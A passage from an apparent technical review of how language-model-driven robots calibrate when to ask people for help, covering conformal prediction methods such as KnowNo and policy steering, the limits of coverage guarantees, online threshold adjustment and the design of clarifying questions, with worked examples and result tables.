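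These results are limited evidence about how a robot with a guaranteed success rate would perform. Mullen and Manocha tried many thresholds and compared the methods at equal success on the test tasks, rather than setting a target success rate and calibrating the threshold to it. Success rates of 60% and 70% are low for a household robot; KnowNo's kitchen test aimed for 85%. Mullen and Manocha also counted a request for help only when more than one option passed the threshold. At high thresholds, probably no option passes in many cases, and a real robot would ask for help then too.

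The kitchen tests include the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", and the prompt check handled hazards like this well. But one of the two worked examples in its prompt is a metal bowl in a microwave, with the answer "False". LAP's success on the field's standard example is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a hazard that isn't in the prompt.

The robot in the kitchen test also had no arm, so it drove up to the object and a person put the object in its basket. LAP's "feasibility" therefore measures whether an action makes sense in the scene, not whether a particular gripper can pick up a particular bowl.

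### Doubt about what is in the scene

KnowNo assumes that the text describing the scene is correct, which Ren and colleagues name as one of its main limitations. Mullen and Manocha ran a small test without this assumption, using a vision-language model to describe 20 scenes from images. In four scenes, the descriptions included objects that were not there. The context check cannot catch these errors because the imaginary objects are on the list it uses. The perception check, which looks for each object in the image again, helped screen them out. Apart from that, the context check still worked better than the perception check in this test.

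*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) calibrates over regions of the camera image that might show the object the person means. One of its policies follows KnowNo in keeping every region whose probability passes a calibrated threshold, so that the set contains the right object with a chosen probability. The robot then checks these regions with the person until it finds the object. A variant treats each region separately and lets the robot grasp or remove an object when the case is clear.

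This makes the calibration account for recognition errors, because a confusing image produces more candidate regions and therefore more questions. The calibration still can't help if the right object is missing from the candidates. The same paper also describes a policy that searches over sequences of actions and weighs the information each would yield against the burden of moving or asking. A robot using this policy could move an object aside to see better when that is less of a burden than interrupting someone.

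### Scoring movements instead of plans

Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot planned correctly in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of its tasks, because its low-level policy carried out about 86% of actions successfully. With that policy, the planner would need to be right about 99% of the time for the robot to complete 85% of its tasks. Asking for help more often could not raise the completion rate above about 86%.

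Yuan and colleagues therefore replace the planner's written options with movements that the low-level policy actually proposes. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, works like this:

1. The low-level policy, trained on human demonstrations, proposes ten movements for the current scene.
2. A world model, a neural network trained to predict what the cameras will see, predicts the outcome of each movement.
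3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin". The program merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above".
4. A second vision-language model scores the descriptions against the instruction, and conformal prediction turns the scores into a prediction set.

If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and scores the options again. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movement by remote control. Yuan and colleagues later use these corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the original policy's movements, then recalibrate.

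#### Scoring through possible intentions

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident when they score the descriptions directly. If all ten movements put a block in the right-hand hole, the model tends to favour that outcome even when the person might have meant the left one. Yuan and colleagues reduce this bias by having the model first list what the person could have meant. It gives each possible intention a probability, scores the options separately under each, and the program adds up the results:

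P(option | instruction) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction)

One example is an instruction to put the block in the hole on the person's dominant-hand side. Suppose the model gives a 0.7 probability that the person is right-handed and 0.3 that they are left-handed, and all ten movements go to the right. If the person is right-handed, the right-hand hole scores 0.95 and "none of the above" scores 0.05. If the person is left-handed, the scores are reversed. The right-hand hole then gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, and "none of the above" gets 0.32. Both pass a threshold of 0.3, so the robot asks. If the person turns out to be left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, so the robot recognizes that it lacks the skill and requests a correction instead of putting the block in the wrong hole.

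Yuan and colleagues had the model state its probabilities in words. When they used its token probabilities instead, the scores often favoured particular options for no good reason, and the simpler scoring methods missed many valid options on ambiguous instructions. This fits the earlier evidence of bias towards particular answer letters.

#### Covering every acceptable option

KnowNo calibrates on the highest-scoring acceptable action, but Yuan and colleagues use the lowest-scoring one. Like KnowNo, they also take the lowest value across the stages of a longer task. The nonconformity score of a task is

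κ = 1 − min over stages (min over acceptable options P(option))

Suppose a robot is told to "put the cup in a bin" when there are two bins, and the left bin scores 0.60 and the right 0.35. KnowNo's rule gives a nonconformity score of 0.40, and Yuan and colleagues' rule gives 0.65. If calibration tasks like this one determined the threshold, it would be 0.60 under KnowNo's rule, and the robot would use the left bin without asking. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, the threshold would be 0.35, so both bins would pass and the robot would ask.

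Which rule is better depends on what "acceptable" means. KnowNo's rule avoids an unnecessary question if the person doesn't mind which bin the robot uses, but it lets the robot guess if the instruction fits both bins and the person has one in mind. Yuan and colleagues want the robot to stop guessing, and they accept extra questions in return. Their rule also keeps the threshold at or below 0.5 when the target is 85%, because half of their calibration instructions are ambiguous and two acceptable options cannot both score above 0.5.

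#### Results of policy steering

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a physical arm that put a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes, and on a simulated arm that placed a nut on a peg. They calibrated with 80 scenarios, half of them ambiguous, and tested on 40. The ideal prediction set would hold two options for an ambiguous instruction and one otherwise. With conformal prediction, the intention-based score reached the 85% coverage target and gave the best balance between coverage and how often the robot asked for help on all three tasks. Results were worse when the model reasoned step by step before scoring, and in some tests the robot asked for help in nearly 100% of cases. A model that reasons without labelled examples to imitate may find ambiguity even in clear instructions.

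The robot's behaviour was compared with that of Forewarn, an earlier system that selects movements in a similar way but does not calibrate its scores. The table shows the results for ambiguous instructions in the cup task, with 20 trials per system.

| System | Correct movement | Rightly called for help | Wrong movement | Needlessly called for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
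| Policy steering with questions | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Policy steering with questions, after retraining | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios, which seems to be the rise from 50% to 80%. Asking questions alone added 15 percentage points, or three trials out of 20, and retraining on human corrections added the other 15.

The success rate arguably understates what calibration achieved, because it excludes cases where the robot correctly recognised that none of the movements would work. With those cases included, the robot made the right decision in 90% of trials with questions, compared with 50% for Forewarn, and wrong movements fell from eight to two. After retraining, wrong movements rose to four because the robot then acted in every trial. With only 20 trials, that rise could easily be chance, but it is worth watching for in a robot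 that keeps learning.

In the simulated task, Forewarn failed with every ambiguous instruction, mostly because it called for help needlessly. Policy steering with questions succeeded in 55% of those trials, and in 65% after retraining. An uncalibrated model can apparently call for help too often on one task and too rarely on another.

Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of time steps in which a person controlled the robot, counting each question as one step. They compared their method with two ways of collecting corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over at will. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot hands over control when several copies of its policy disagree.

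| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

A robot using EnsembleDAgger asks for so much help because disagreement about a movement triggers a question even when it doesn't matter, such as when there are many good ways to grasp a cup. The comparison leaves out the effort of watching the robot under HG-DAgger, which probably makes policy steering look worse than it is. On the other hand, it counts a question as only one time step, which is too little when someone has to come from another room to answer.

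Policy steering no longer assumes that the robot can carry out any plan, but it does assume that the world model predicts outcomes correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. Yuan and colleagues blame the world model for the weaker results with the block and the nut, where success depends on precise contact. The instructions in the physical tests came from the same list of sentences as those in the calibration set, so the tests don't show how the robot would handle unfamiliar wording.

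### Robots without a separate planner

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a model does not produce a list of possible actions for KnowNo to score. Policy steering should still work in principle, because it needs only a policy that can propose varied movements, but its tests used a different kind of policy.

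These models need a way to withhold action. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports simulated tests of six of them with missing or meaningless instructions. All six moved the robot in every episode, even when the instruction was empty, and five often completed a task that nobody had requested. With two of the models, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it moved. One of several remedies the researchers tried keeps the robot still if its first planned movements nearly match those for an empty instruction, a sign that the instruction has had little effect.

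Some of these models produce movements as tokens, as language models do with text, so their token probabilities can be used as a measure of uncertainty. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes a system that feeds these measures, step by step, to a small network trained to decide when the robot should ask for help. The system was most reliable with detailed labels, but coarser labels also worked acceptably. The researchers used conformal prediction only as a diagnostic baseline and concluded that policies that act over many steps need methods designed for them.

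Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, look for ambiguity in how the model connects words to objects. Their system builds a three-dimensional map of the objects in the scene and matches each sub-goal to one of them. If the model's attention is spread over several objects, the entropy of that attention is high and the robot asks for clarification. This raised the rate of clarification on ambiguous inputs from 9% to 81% without reducing success on clear ones. However, success on clear inputs doesn't show how often the robot asked about them needlessly.

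Other work applies conformal prediction to failures during a movement. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE, which trains a small network, or probe, on the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. At every time step, the probe estimates the risk that the attempt will fail, and the robot raises an alarm if the estimate crosses a threshold that varies over time. A robot could use such an alarm to call for help, although detecting a failure is different from clarifying an instruction.

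*FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold using successful runs only, so its calibration means something quite different from KnowNo's. If a threshold is set so that 90% of successful runs stay below it throughout, at most about 10% of future successful runs should trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but not missed failures. With useless scores, KnowNo asks about almost everything, while a failure detector calibrated this way would miss about 90% of failures without violating its guarantee.

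An alarm also doesn't show what kind of help the robot needs. The robot needs a physical correction if it drops a cup, but it needs to ask a question if it picks the wrong one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a probe that detects failures and identifies their type. On a real robot, three versions of the probe identified the type correctly in 54% to 57% of cases on familiar tasks, but in only 13% to 22% on unfamiliar tasks, where random guessing would score 20%.

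## Conditions under which the success guarantee fails

The robot's success guarantee holds only if new tasks are exchangeable with the calibration tasks, which in practice means that both come from the same source in the same proportions. Researchers can arrange this by drawing both sets from one list of instructions, but someone who uses the robot at home can't. Even with exchangeable tasks, the guarantee applies only to the average success rate across tasks, and some tasks count as successes even though the person had to do the robot's planning.

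### New homes, new speakers and new models

The right action can be harder to identify in a new home. Suppose a builder calibrates the robot in kitchens with two bowls, but the family that buys it owns six similar ones. The planner now divides its confidence among six bowls, so the score for the one the family means falls below the calibrated threshold more often than the builder allowed for.

A new person may phrase instructions differently from those used to compute the threshold. In the tabletop tests by Ren and colleagues, the robot needed far more help with vague positions than with unusual names for objects. A threshold computed only from instructions with unusual names would presumably be too high for someone who often uses vague positions such as "next to".

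The guarantee can also fail when people use the same words to mean something different from what they meant during calibration. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tasks, a person who says "Put the Coke in the drawer" is equally likely to mean the top drawer or the bottom one. Suppose the planner favours the top drawer, and the robot is then used in a household that keeps its drinks in the bottom one. The scene and the scores could be identical, so the robot could not detect the change from its input, but it would leave the right action out of its prediction set more often than the calibration allowed for.

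Replacing the language model breaks exchangeability even if the home and the people stay the same, because the threshold was set using the old model's scores. If the threshold is 0.21 and the new planner is as overconfident as GPT-4.1 was in the puzzle study, the robot would hardly ever ask for help, because no other option can reach 0.21 when one scores 0.97. Its success rate would then drop to roughly the planner's own accuracy. A builder who rents the model from another company may not know when it changes.

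A change can also make the tasks easier. The robot then exceeds its target, but asks more questions than it needs to.

### Tests on changed tasks

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo and introspective planning on three sets of kitchen tasks that differed from the calibration set: 200 clear instructions, 200 ambiguous ones, and 100 new scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. KnowNo's target success rate was 85%. They tested only the direct version of introspective planning, which does not use conformal prediction.

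| Test set | Model | KnowNo success | KnowNo help rate | Introspective success | Introspective help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | GPT-4 | 83.0% | 72.0% | 99.5% | 68.5% |
| All clear | GPT-4 | 95.0% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 1.0% |
| All ambiguous | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 85.5% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Novel | GPT-4 | 85.0% | 61.0% | 92.0% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary mix | GPT-3.5 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 92.0% | 69.0% |
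| All clear | GPT-3.5 | 90.5% | 67.0% | 91.0% | 14.5% |
| All ambiguous | GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| Novel | GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

KnowNo's success rate never fell clearly below the target. Its lowest rate was 80%, on the novel tasks with GPT-3.5. Chance could explain that shortfall in a sample of 100 tasks, and KnowNo had reached only 83% on the ordinary mix. The changed conditions showed more clearly that KnowNo asks unnecessary questions. On the all-clear set, where no task requires a question, it asked in 36.5% of tasks with GPT-4 and 67% with GPT-3.5.

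These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. With GPT-4, KnowNo succeeded in 95% of the clear tasks and 93.5% of the ambiguous ones, but in only 83% of the ordinary mix. If the mix had simply combined tasks like those in the two special sets, KnowNo would have succeeded in about 94% of it. The special sets were therefore probably easier in some other way, and the tests provide little evidence of how KnowNo performs when tasks become harder. The published tables may also contain a copying error, since one prompting baseline has the same nine figures for both models.

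Introspective planning with GPT-4 dropped more on the novel tasks, from 99.5% to 92%, but still did better than KnowNo. A calibrated version might be less reliable on novel tasks than these figures suggest, because such tasks have no close match among the stored explanations, so the right action may score lower than the right actions in the calibration set.

Ren and colleagues' tests under other conditions don't show whether the guarantee holds when conditions change after calibration. In their test with the two-armed robot, they drew the calibration and test examples from the same all-ambiguous source, so conditions didn't change between the two. They also apparently recalibrated for each language model they tried.

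### What an average can hide

Suppose that 70% of a person's instructions are clear and 30% are ambiguous. The prediction set contains the right action for 98% of the clear ones but only 55% of the ambiguous ones. Overall coverage is

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.851

so the robot meets a target of 85%. Out of 100 tasks, it fails in about 15, and 13 or 14 of those failures come from the 30 ambiguous instructions. The robot is least reliable on the very instructions for which it has a system for asking.

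Uneven coverage also makes the robot more sensitive to a change of user. If a new user gives as many ambiguous instructions as clear ones, overall coverage falls to 76.5% with the same threshold. It would have stayed at 85% if coverage had been 85% in both groups.

The gap in this example is far wider than the one Liang and colleagues measured, which was 1.5 percentage points with GPT-4 and 6 with GPT-3.5. However, "ambiguous" is a broad category, and coverage could be much worse in a narrower one. Look-alike objects may be one such category, since in the puzzle study they caused many more errors without noticeably lowering the model's confidence.

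### Why no method can cover every instruction

Ideally, the robot would have an 85% chance of including the right action for each individual instruction, a property statisticians call conditional coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate how this differs from average coverage with a doctor who predicts how a drug will change patients' blood pressure. Predictions that are right for 95% of all patients could be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

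Conditional coverage is impossible to achieve in a useful way without assumptions about the source of the data. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs of this for numerical predictions, where the predicted range would have to be infinitely wide on average. For a robot choosing among five options, the argument runs as follows:

1. Pick one exact input, meaning this instruction with this camera image, and any one of the five options, say C.
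2. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that in the second, C is the right action for this input and for others almost indistinguishable from it. Make this group so small that a calibration set will almost never include a member of it.
3. The calibration data then look the same in both worlds, so the program produces the same prediction set for the input.
4. In the second world, the set must contain C at least 85% of the time, so it must do so in the first world too.
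5. The same reasoning applies to A, B, D and E. The set must therefore contain each option at least 85% of the time, or at least 4.25 options on average.

A robot with this guarantee would ask about nearly everything. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) likewise calls the prediction sets of any such method trivial. The result doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as the same sentence with the same written list of objects. A designer could in principle calibrate on each of these inputs separately, but at KnowNo's level of caution this would take at least 29 labelled examples of the same request in the same scene.

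Barber and colleagues also consider the weaker requirement of reaching the target in every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of all inputs. A crude way to meet it is to raise the overall target to 98.5%. If the robot fails in at most 1.5% of all tasks, it fails at most 15% of the time in any such group, even if all the failures fall there. But the higher target requires a low threshold and many questions. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better if the groups can be arbitrary.

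### A threshold for each group

The requirement becomes practical if the builder names a few groups in advance and computes a separate threshold for each. In the example above, ambiguous instructions would get a lower threshold, so the robot would ask about more of them, and clear instructions would get a higher one.

Calibrating each group separately requires more labelling. If a builder splits KnowNo's 400 calibration examples in the same proportions as in the example, only 120 fall in the ambiguous group. The safety margin for such a small sample raises average coverage in that group to about 93%, so the robot asks extra questions. Keeping the original margin would take 400 examples per group. For five groups, that is 2,000 examples, which would take seven and a half hours to label at Ren and colleagues' speed.

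The robot also has to know which group a new task belongs to before it picks a threshold. This is easy if the groups are rooms, users or types of object, but harder if they are clear and ambiguous instructions, because the robot is still trying to find out whether the instruction is ambiguous. It could use another model to sort instructions into "seems clear" and "seems ambiguous". The guarantee would then hold for each of those two groups, but not separately for ambiguous instructions that seemed clear.

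One might instead want coverage among all instructions that resemble the current one. Barber and colleagues show that this is possible only if the collection of possible groups is simple enough for the amount of data. In their setting, if similarity means distance in a space of d dimensions and there are n examples, no useful guarantee is possible once d is at least 2n + 1. With 400 examples, that threshold is 801 dimensions, and the numerical summaries that programs use to compare sentences can have more.

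### When the right action is not on the list

KnowNo's planner proposes only four actions, and sometimes none of them is right. In that case, "an option not listed here" counts as the correct answer, so the task can still succeed if the person supplies the plan. Without this rule, a planner that left out the right action in 20% of tasks could not reach a target success rate of 85%.

The rule also lets a useless planner meet any target. For example, a planner might always make four nonsensical suggestions and give "an option not listed here" a score of 0.9. Every calibration example would then have a nonconformity score of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.9, and every prediction set would contain only that option. Coverage would be 100%, but the person would have to plan every task.

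The help rate might not show this. Liang and colleagues define it as the share of cases in which the set contains more than one option, so this robot would count as never needing help. KnowNo's rule for acting has a similar gap. Taken literally, it would have the robot carry out "an option not listed here" whenever that is the only option in the set, so a real system has to treat that case as a request for help.

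Real planners are much better than this, but the problem gets worse as tasks get harder. In Wang and colleagues' tests with ten robots, the four proposals rarely included a valid one, so a person would usually have had to work out what all ten robots should do next. Planners that choose from a fixed list of moves largely avoid the problem, but their robots can do only what is on the list. For other planners, the calibration labels already record how often "an option not listed here" was the right answer, and researchers could usefully report that figure alongside the success rate.

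### Recalibrating and reweighting

The simplest fix when conditions change is to label new examples and compute a new threshold, as Yuan and colleagues do after they retrain their robot on human corrections. The new threshold restores the full guarantee for the new conditions, but only from that point on, and someone first has to notice the change. A check on 50 labelled tasks would reveal only a large drop in coverage, since chance alone can move the measured coverage by about ten percentage points.

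If the builder knows how much more or less common each kind of task is in the new home, they can reweight the old calibration examples to match. Suppose the calibration set has 280 clear instructions (70%) and 120 ambiguous ones (30%), but 60% of the new family's instructions are ambiguous. Each ambiguous example then gets a weight of 60/30 = 2, and each clear one gets 40/70 ≈ 0.57. The program sets the threshold so that the examples where the right action passes make up the required share of the total weight.

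Reweighting saves labelling but loses some precision. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 400 to about 280. The builder also has to know or estimate the new proportions, and any error in them affects the coverage. Reweighting can't help with objects missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples of them to reweight. It also assumes that the right action for a given scene and instruction stays the same, so it wouldn't help the family that keeps its drinks in the bottom drawer.

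### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online methods change the threshold after every task. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the tolerated error rate and recomputes the threshold from past scores. A simpler relative, quantile tracking, adjusts q, the cutoff on the nonconformity score, directly:

new q = q + γ × (miss − ε)

Here miss is 1 if the prediction set left out the right action and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, a miss raises q by 0.0425, so more options pass next time. A set that contains the right action lowers q by 0.0075. The increases and decreases balance when about 15% of the sets miss.

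This works for any sequence of tasks, exchangeable or not. The total change in q after T tasks equals γ times the number of misses in excess of εT. But q cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because misses stop when q is above 1 and every option passes, while every set misses when q is below 0 and no option passes. The miss rate must therefore be within (1 + γ)/(γT) of ε. With γ = 0.05, this bound is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 tasks, but 21 points after 100, which is too loose to be useful.

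The user no longer has any guarantee about the next task. After a change, the robot has to make mistakes before the threshold moves, and the method compensates later by making it more cautious. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024) point out in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* that a robot that offered every option 85% of the time and none the rest of the time would satisfy the same long-run guarantee.

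### Learning only from questions

The update also requires feedback after each task on whether the set contained the right action. When the robot asks for help, the person's answer gives this feedback. When the robot acts alone and nobody comments, it gets none, even though wrong actions taken without asking are the mistakes it most needs to learn about.

Suppose a robot exactly meets a success target of 85%. In 100 tasks, it asks for help 60 times, and the right action is missing from its set of candidate actions in 2 of those cases. It acts alone in the other 40 tasks and is wrong in 13. If it updates its threshold only after asking, it measures a miss rate of about 3%, well below the 15% the target allows, so it raises the threshold. It then asks less often and detects even fewer of its mistakes.

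Ge and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem, in which the system always learns whether its set contained the right answer, but sees that answer only if it did. In their experiments, adaptive conformal inference failed to reach the required coverage when it updated only on the answers it saw. Their method starts by offering every option and raises the threshold only when it is statistically safe. It never lowers the threshold, so it can't respond if tasks later become harder. With a target of 85% and a horizon of 1,000 tasks, their formula keeps the full list for about the first 300 tasks, so the method saves little work compared with labelling a calibration set. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops the assumption that tasks keep coming from one source, but still assumes the system sees the right answer whenever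 its set contains it. A household robot would get the feedback either method needs only if people reliably objected to wrong actions, so that it could take silence as approval.

Another approach is to check some tasks at random. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) divide each update to the threshold by the probability of getting feedback. If that probability is one in five, each observed result counts five times as much. The long-run guarantee then still holds, though presumably only on average over which results the robot sees, since a run with no feedback would never change the threshold. The probability must also be above zero for every task, including those where the robot would not otherwise ask for help.

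ConformalDAgger is a system for a robot arm that learns movements from a person's demonstrations. It predicts a range for the person's next movement and asks for help when the range becomes too wide. In a simulated task, the arm learned to put a cup in one place, and after five rounds of practice the simulated expert switched to a different place. The expert had been stepping in about 20% of the time. As soon as the goal changed, this rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with the disagreement-based EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's ranges missed the expert's movement at most 40% of the time, and this rate later fell to 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's miss rate peaked at 100% and settled at 40%.

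Zhao and colleagues also tested a physical arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger asked for more help than EnsembleDAgger and learned a clearer zigzag. However, it had no clear advantage in simulation when the arm's starting position changed instead of the person's goal. A miss rate of 20% is also twice the 10% limit the researchers set in the whiteboard test. They acknowledge that a long-run guarantee is poorly suited to robots because they work for a limited time, and their program resets its ranges at the start of every round. ConformalDAgger corrects movements, so these results are only indirect evidence about a planner that interprets instructions.

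In both tests, the robot received feedback at random 20% of the time, regardless of its confidence. In the whiteboard test, the program got this feedback by prompting the person. A household robot would need something similar, so it would have to ask some questions it had no other reason to ask.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, take this to its limit. Their system either acts or asks, and it never finds out whether an action was right. It asks at random in a share T^(−1/3) of T tasks, which is 100 questions in 1,000 tasks, and uses the answers to estimate how well each of M candidate thresholds would have done. From their bound on the system's losses, one can work out that expected coverage is at least

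β − T^(−1/3) × (1 + 2√(ln M))

where β is a number the user chooses. With 20 candidate thresholds, the second term is 45 percentage points after 1,000 tasks, and it takes about 700,000 tasks to bring it down to 5. Skalse and colleagues report that actual coverage can be higher than the bound, and they have in mind the monitoring of language models, which may handle that many cases. A household robot will not. Their guarantee also assumes that the sequence of tasks is fixed in advance, whereas a person who has heard the same question several times will probably start to phrase the instruction differently.

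## The question, the answer and the cost of interrupting people

When several options pass the threshold, the robot has to turn them into a question, and somebody has to answer it. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that both steps go well. A confusing question or a mistaken answer can still lead to the wrong action, and even a good question takes up a person's time and attention.

### From a prediction set to a question

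In its simplest form, KnowNo shows the person the prediction set and lets them choose. In food sorting, the set might contain "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate". Ren and colleagues suggest simple rules that turn this pair into "Do you like peanut butter or not?" For the kitchen robot and the two-armed robot, they had the language model write the question. If the set contained both bowls, the question "Plastic or metal?" would be enough.

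A question this short doesn't offer "neither" as an answer, even when both options are wrong. If "an option not listed here" is also in the set, the question needs a third choice, such as "or something else?", and the person then has to explain what to do.

Irrelevant options make a question even worse. In the scene where the person wants the Coke put in a drawer, the language model's four proposals were the top drawer, the bottom drawer, "pick up the coke" and "pick up the pepsi". If all four passed the threshold, the robot would have to include them all in its question. The Pepsi has nothing to do with the request, so the person may think that the robot misheard and repeat the instruction instead of naming a drawer. "Pick up the coke" is the first step towards either drawer, so someone who agrees to it has not said which drawer they want. Coverage does not measure these problems, so Liang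 and colleagues counted contaminated sets separately.

An option the robot offers can also be ambiguous. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) describes a two-armed robot that sorts household items into bins. KnowNo's planner might refer to a bin by the pot inside it when two bins contain a pot. If the person chooses that option, the robot still won't know which bin to use.

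### Choosing the question that narrows the options most

If the robot can ask about colour, size or the text on a label, it should prefer the question whose answer rules out the most candidates. The usual measure is information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) use it in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* to choose which visual attribute to ask about. They cite work from 2013 that selected a robot's questions by how much they reduced entropy.

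Suppose there are N candidate objects, all equally likely, and nᵥ of them have the value v for attribute a (for instance, two of them are brown). The information gain of asking about a is

IG(a) = log₂ N − Σ (nᵥ/N) × log₂ nᵥ

One of Terashima and colleagues' scenes has four stuffed animals: a koala, a white character, a hedgehog and a dog. The uncertainty before any question is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose the koala is grey and the hedgehog and the dog are both brown. Asking about colour then identifies the animal if the answer is grey or white, but leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, if the answer is brown. The answer is brown half the time, so the question reduces uncertainty by an average of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

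| Question | How it divides the four animals | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Which size? (all the same size) | 4 | 0 bits |
| Is it the koala? | 1 and 3 | 0.81 bits |
| Which colour? | 1, 1 and 2 | 1.5 bits |
| Which animal? | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 2 bits |

For this scene their system asked, "Which stuffed animal would you like: the gray, white, or brown one?" With three colours for four animals, at least two animals share a colour, so a person who wants one of those would face a second question. A question that named the animals would have avoided this. The system didn't ask one because it chooses among six fixed attributes (colour, size, shape, text, material and illustration), and the kind of animal is not one of them.

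Information gain also does not account for question length. An attribute that differs for every object always scores highest, so a robot facing a shelf of twelve books could read out twelve titles. Treating all candidates as equally likely also discards the planner's confidence scores. If the koala scored 0.7 and the other three candidates 0.1 each, the total uncertainty would be only 1.36 bits, and asking "Is it the koala?" would remove 0.88 bits with a yes-or-no answer.

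### Questions that people find easy to answer

A question can divide the candidate objects perfectly and still be hard to answer. Terashima and colleagues therefore asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and how useful for identification they were. People ranked text first for books, drinks and packaged treats, colour first for cups and bins, and shape first for stuffed toys. When two attributes have the same information gain, the system asks about the one that people ranked higher.

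Material came second to last in all six categories, and size came last. "Plastic or metal?" may therefore be harder to answer than it looks, and "The blue bowl or the grey one?" might work better. However, the survey did not include bowls, and people may remember the material better when it determines whether something can go in the microwave.

Terashima and colleagues tested the questions with crowdworkers on 120 photographed scenes. Each participant answered three questions about a scene and ranked them by how easy they were to answer. The vision-language model then had to locate the right object from the answer.

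| How the system chose the question | Right object located | Average rank (1 = easiest) |
|---|---|---|
| The model asked freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| The model chose one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, with ties broken by the survey | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The model's free-form questions tended to be long and to mix several attributes, which people disliked. But they worked better than shorter questions about a single attribute the model chose, so brevity alone doesn't make a question effective.

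The test doesn't show how much the survey contributed, because Terashima and colleagues did not try information gain without it. They also selected scenes where one well-chosen attribute was enough to identify the target, which suits their method. Each exchange ended after one answer, and they leave recovery from wrong answers to future work.

### Using cues and habits instead of a question

Sometimes the robot can find out what a person wants without asking. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that works beside a person on a short list of tasks and guesses from the person's movement which task comes next. Each task gets the score

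exp(−0.3 × d + c)

where d is the person's distance from it in metres and c is the cosine of the angle between the person's heading and the direction of the task. Suppose two tasks are each two metres away, one straight ahead of the person and one straight behind. They score 1.49 and 0.20, or 88% and 12% once scaled to add up to 1. The program smooths these figures over time, and the drone changes its target only if one task reaches 50%. If that task needs both of them, the drone joins the person. If not, it does something else.

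In a physical test with a person steering a ground vehicle, this cut the time to finish all the tasks to 20.6 seconds, from 27.6 seconds with a drone that always went to the nearest task. The drone's top guess was right 95% of the time. In simulation it was right 91% of the time when the person moved purposefully, but only 71% when their movements were ambiguous. A question would be most useful in those ambiguous cases, but the drone cannot yet ask one because the system chooses either cue reading or dialogue in advance, according to the type of task. Fang and colleagues leave switching between them to future work.

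A person's habits can also help a robot choose what to offer. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that tracks which tasks a person does alone and which they hand over to the robot. A vision-language model rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and memory. From these ratings, a small statistical model learns what kind of work the person tends to delegate. When the person makes a vague request, the system lists possible ways to help and scores each by multiplying its relevance to the situation by the probability that this person would want help with it. It then offers the one with the highest score as a question, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?"

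Aliasghari and Nejat tested it with the request "help me with the laundry" and three invented user histories. For a user who had delegated tasks that involved reaching high, it most often suggested fetching a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. For one who avoided bending down, it most often suggested picking up a sock from the floor, and for one who avoided heavy lifting, fetching the detergent. At least one of the top two suggestions matched the user's pattern in nine of ten trials for the first user and in all ten for each of the others. When the researchers removed the learned preferences, neither of the top two matched in seven trials for the first user and six for the third.

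The suggestions took about a minute to generate (56 to 76 seconds on average), which is a long time for a user to wait. Having the model reason less cut this to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the counts fell to 8, 10 and 7. Nobody outside the project used the system. In the trials with a physical robot, a member of the research team played the user, so it is not yet known whether the suggestions match what people want. PARAssist also has no calibrated threshold, so it cannot guarantee a success rate.

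### When people answer wrongly

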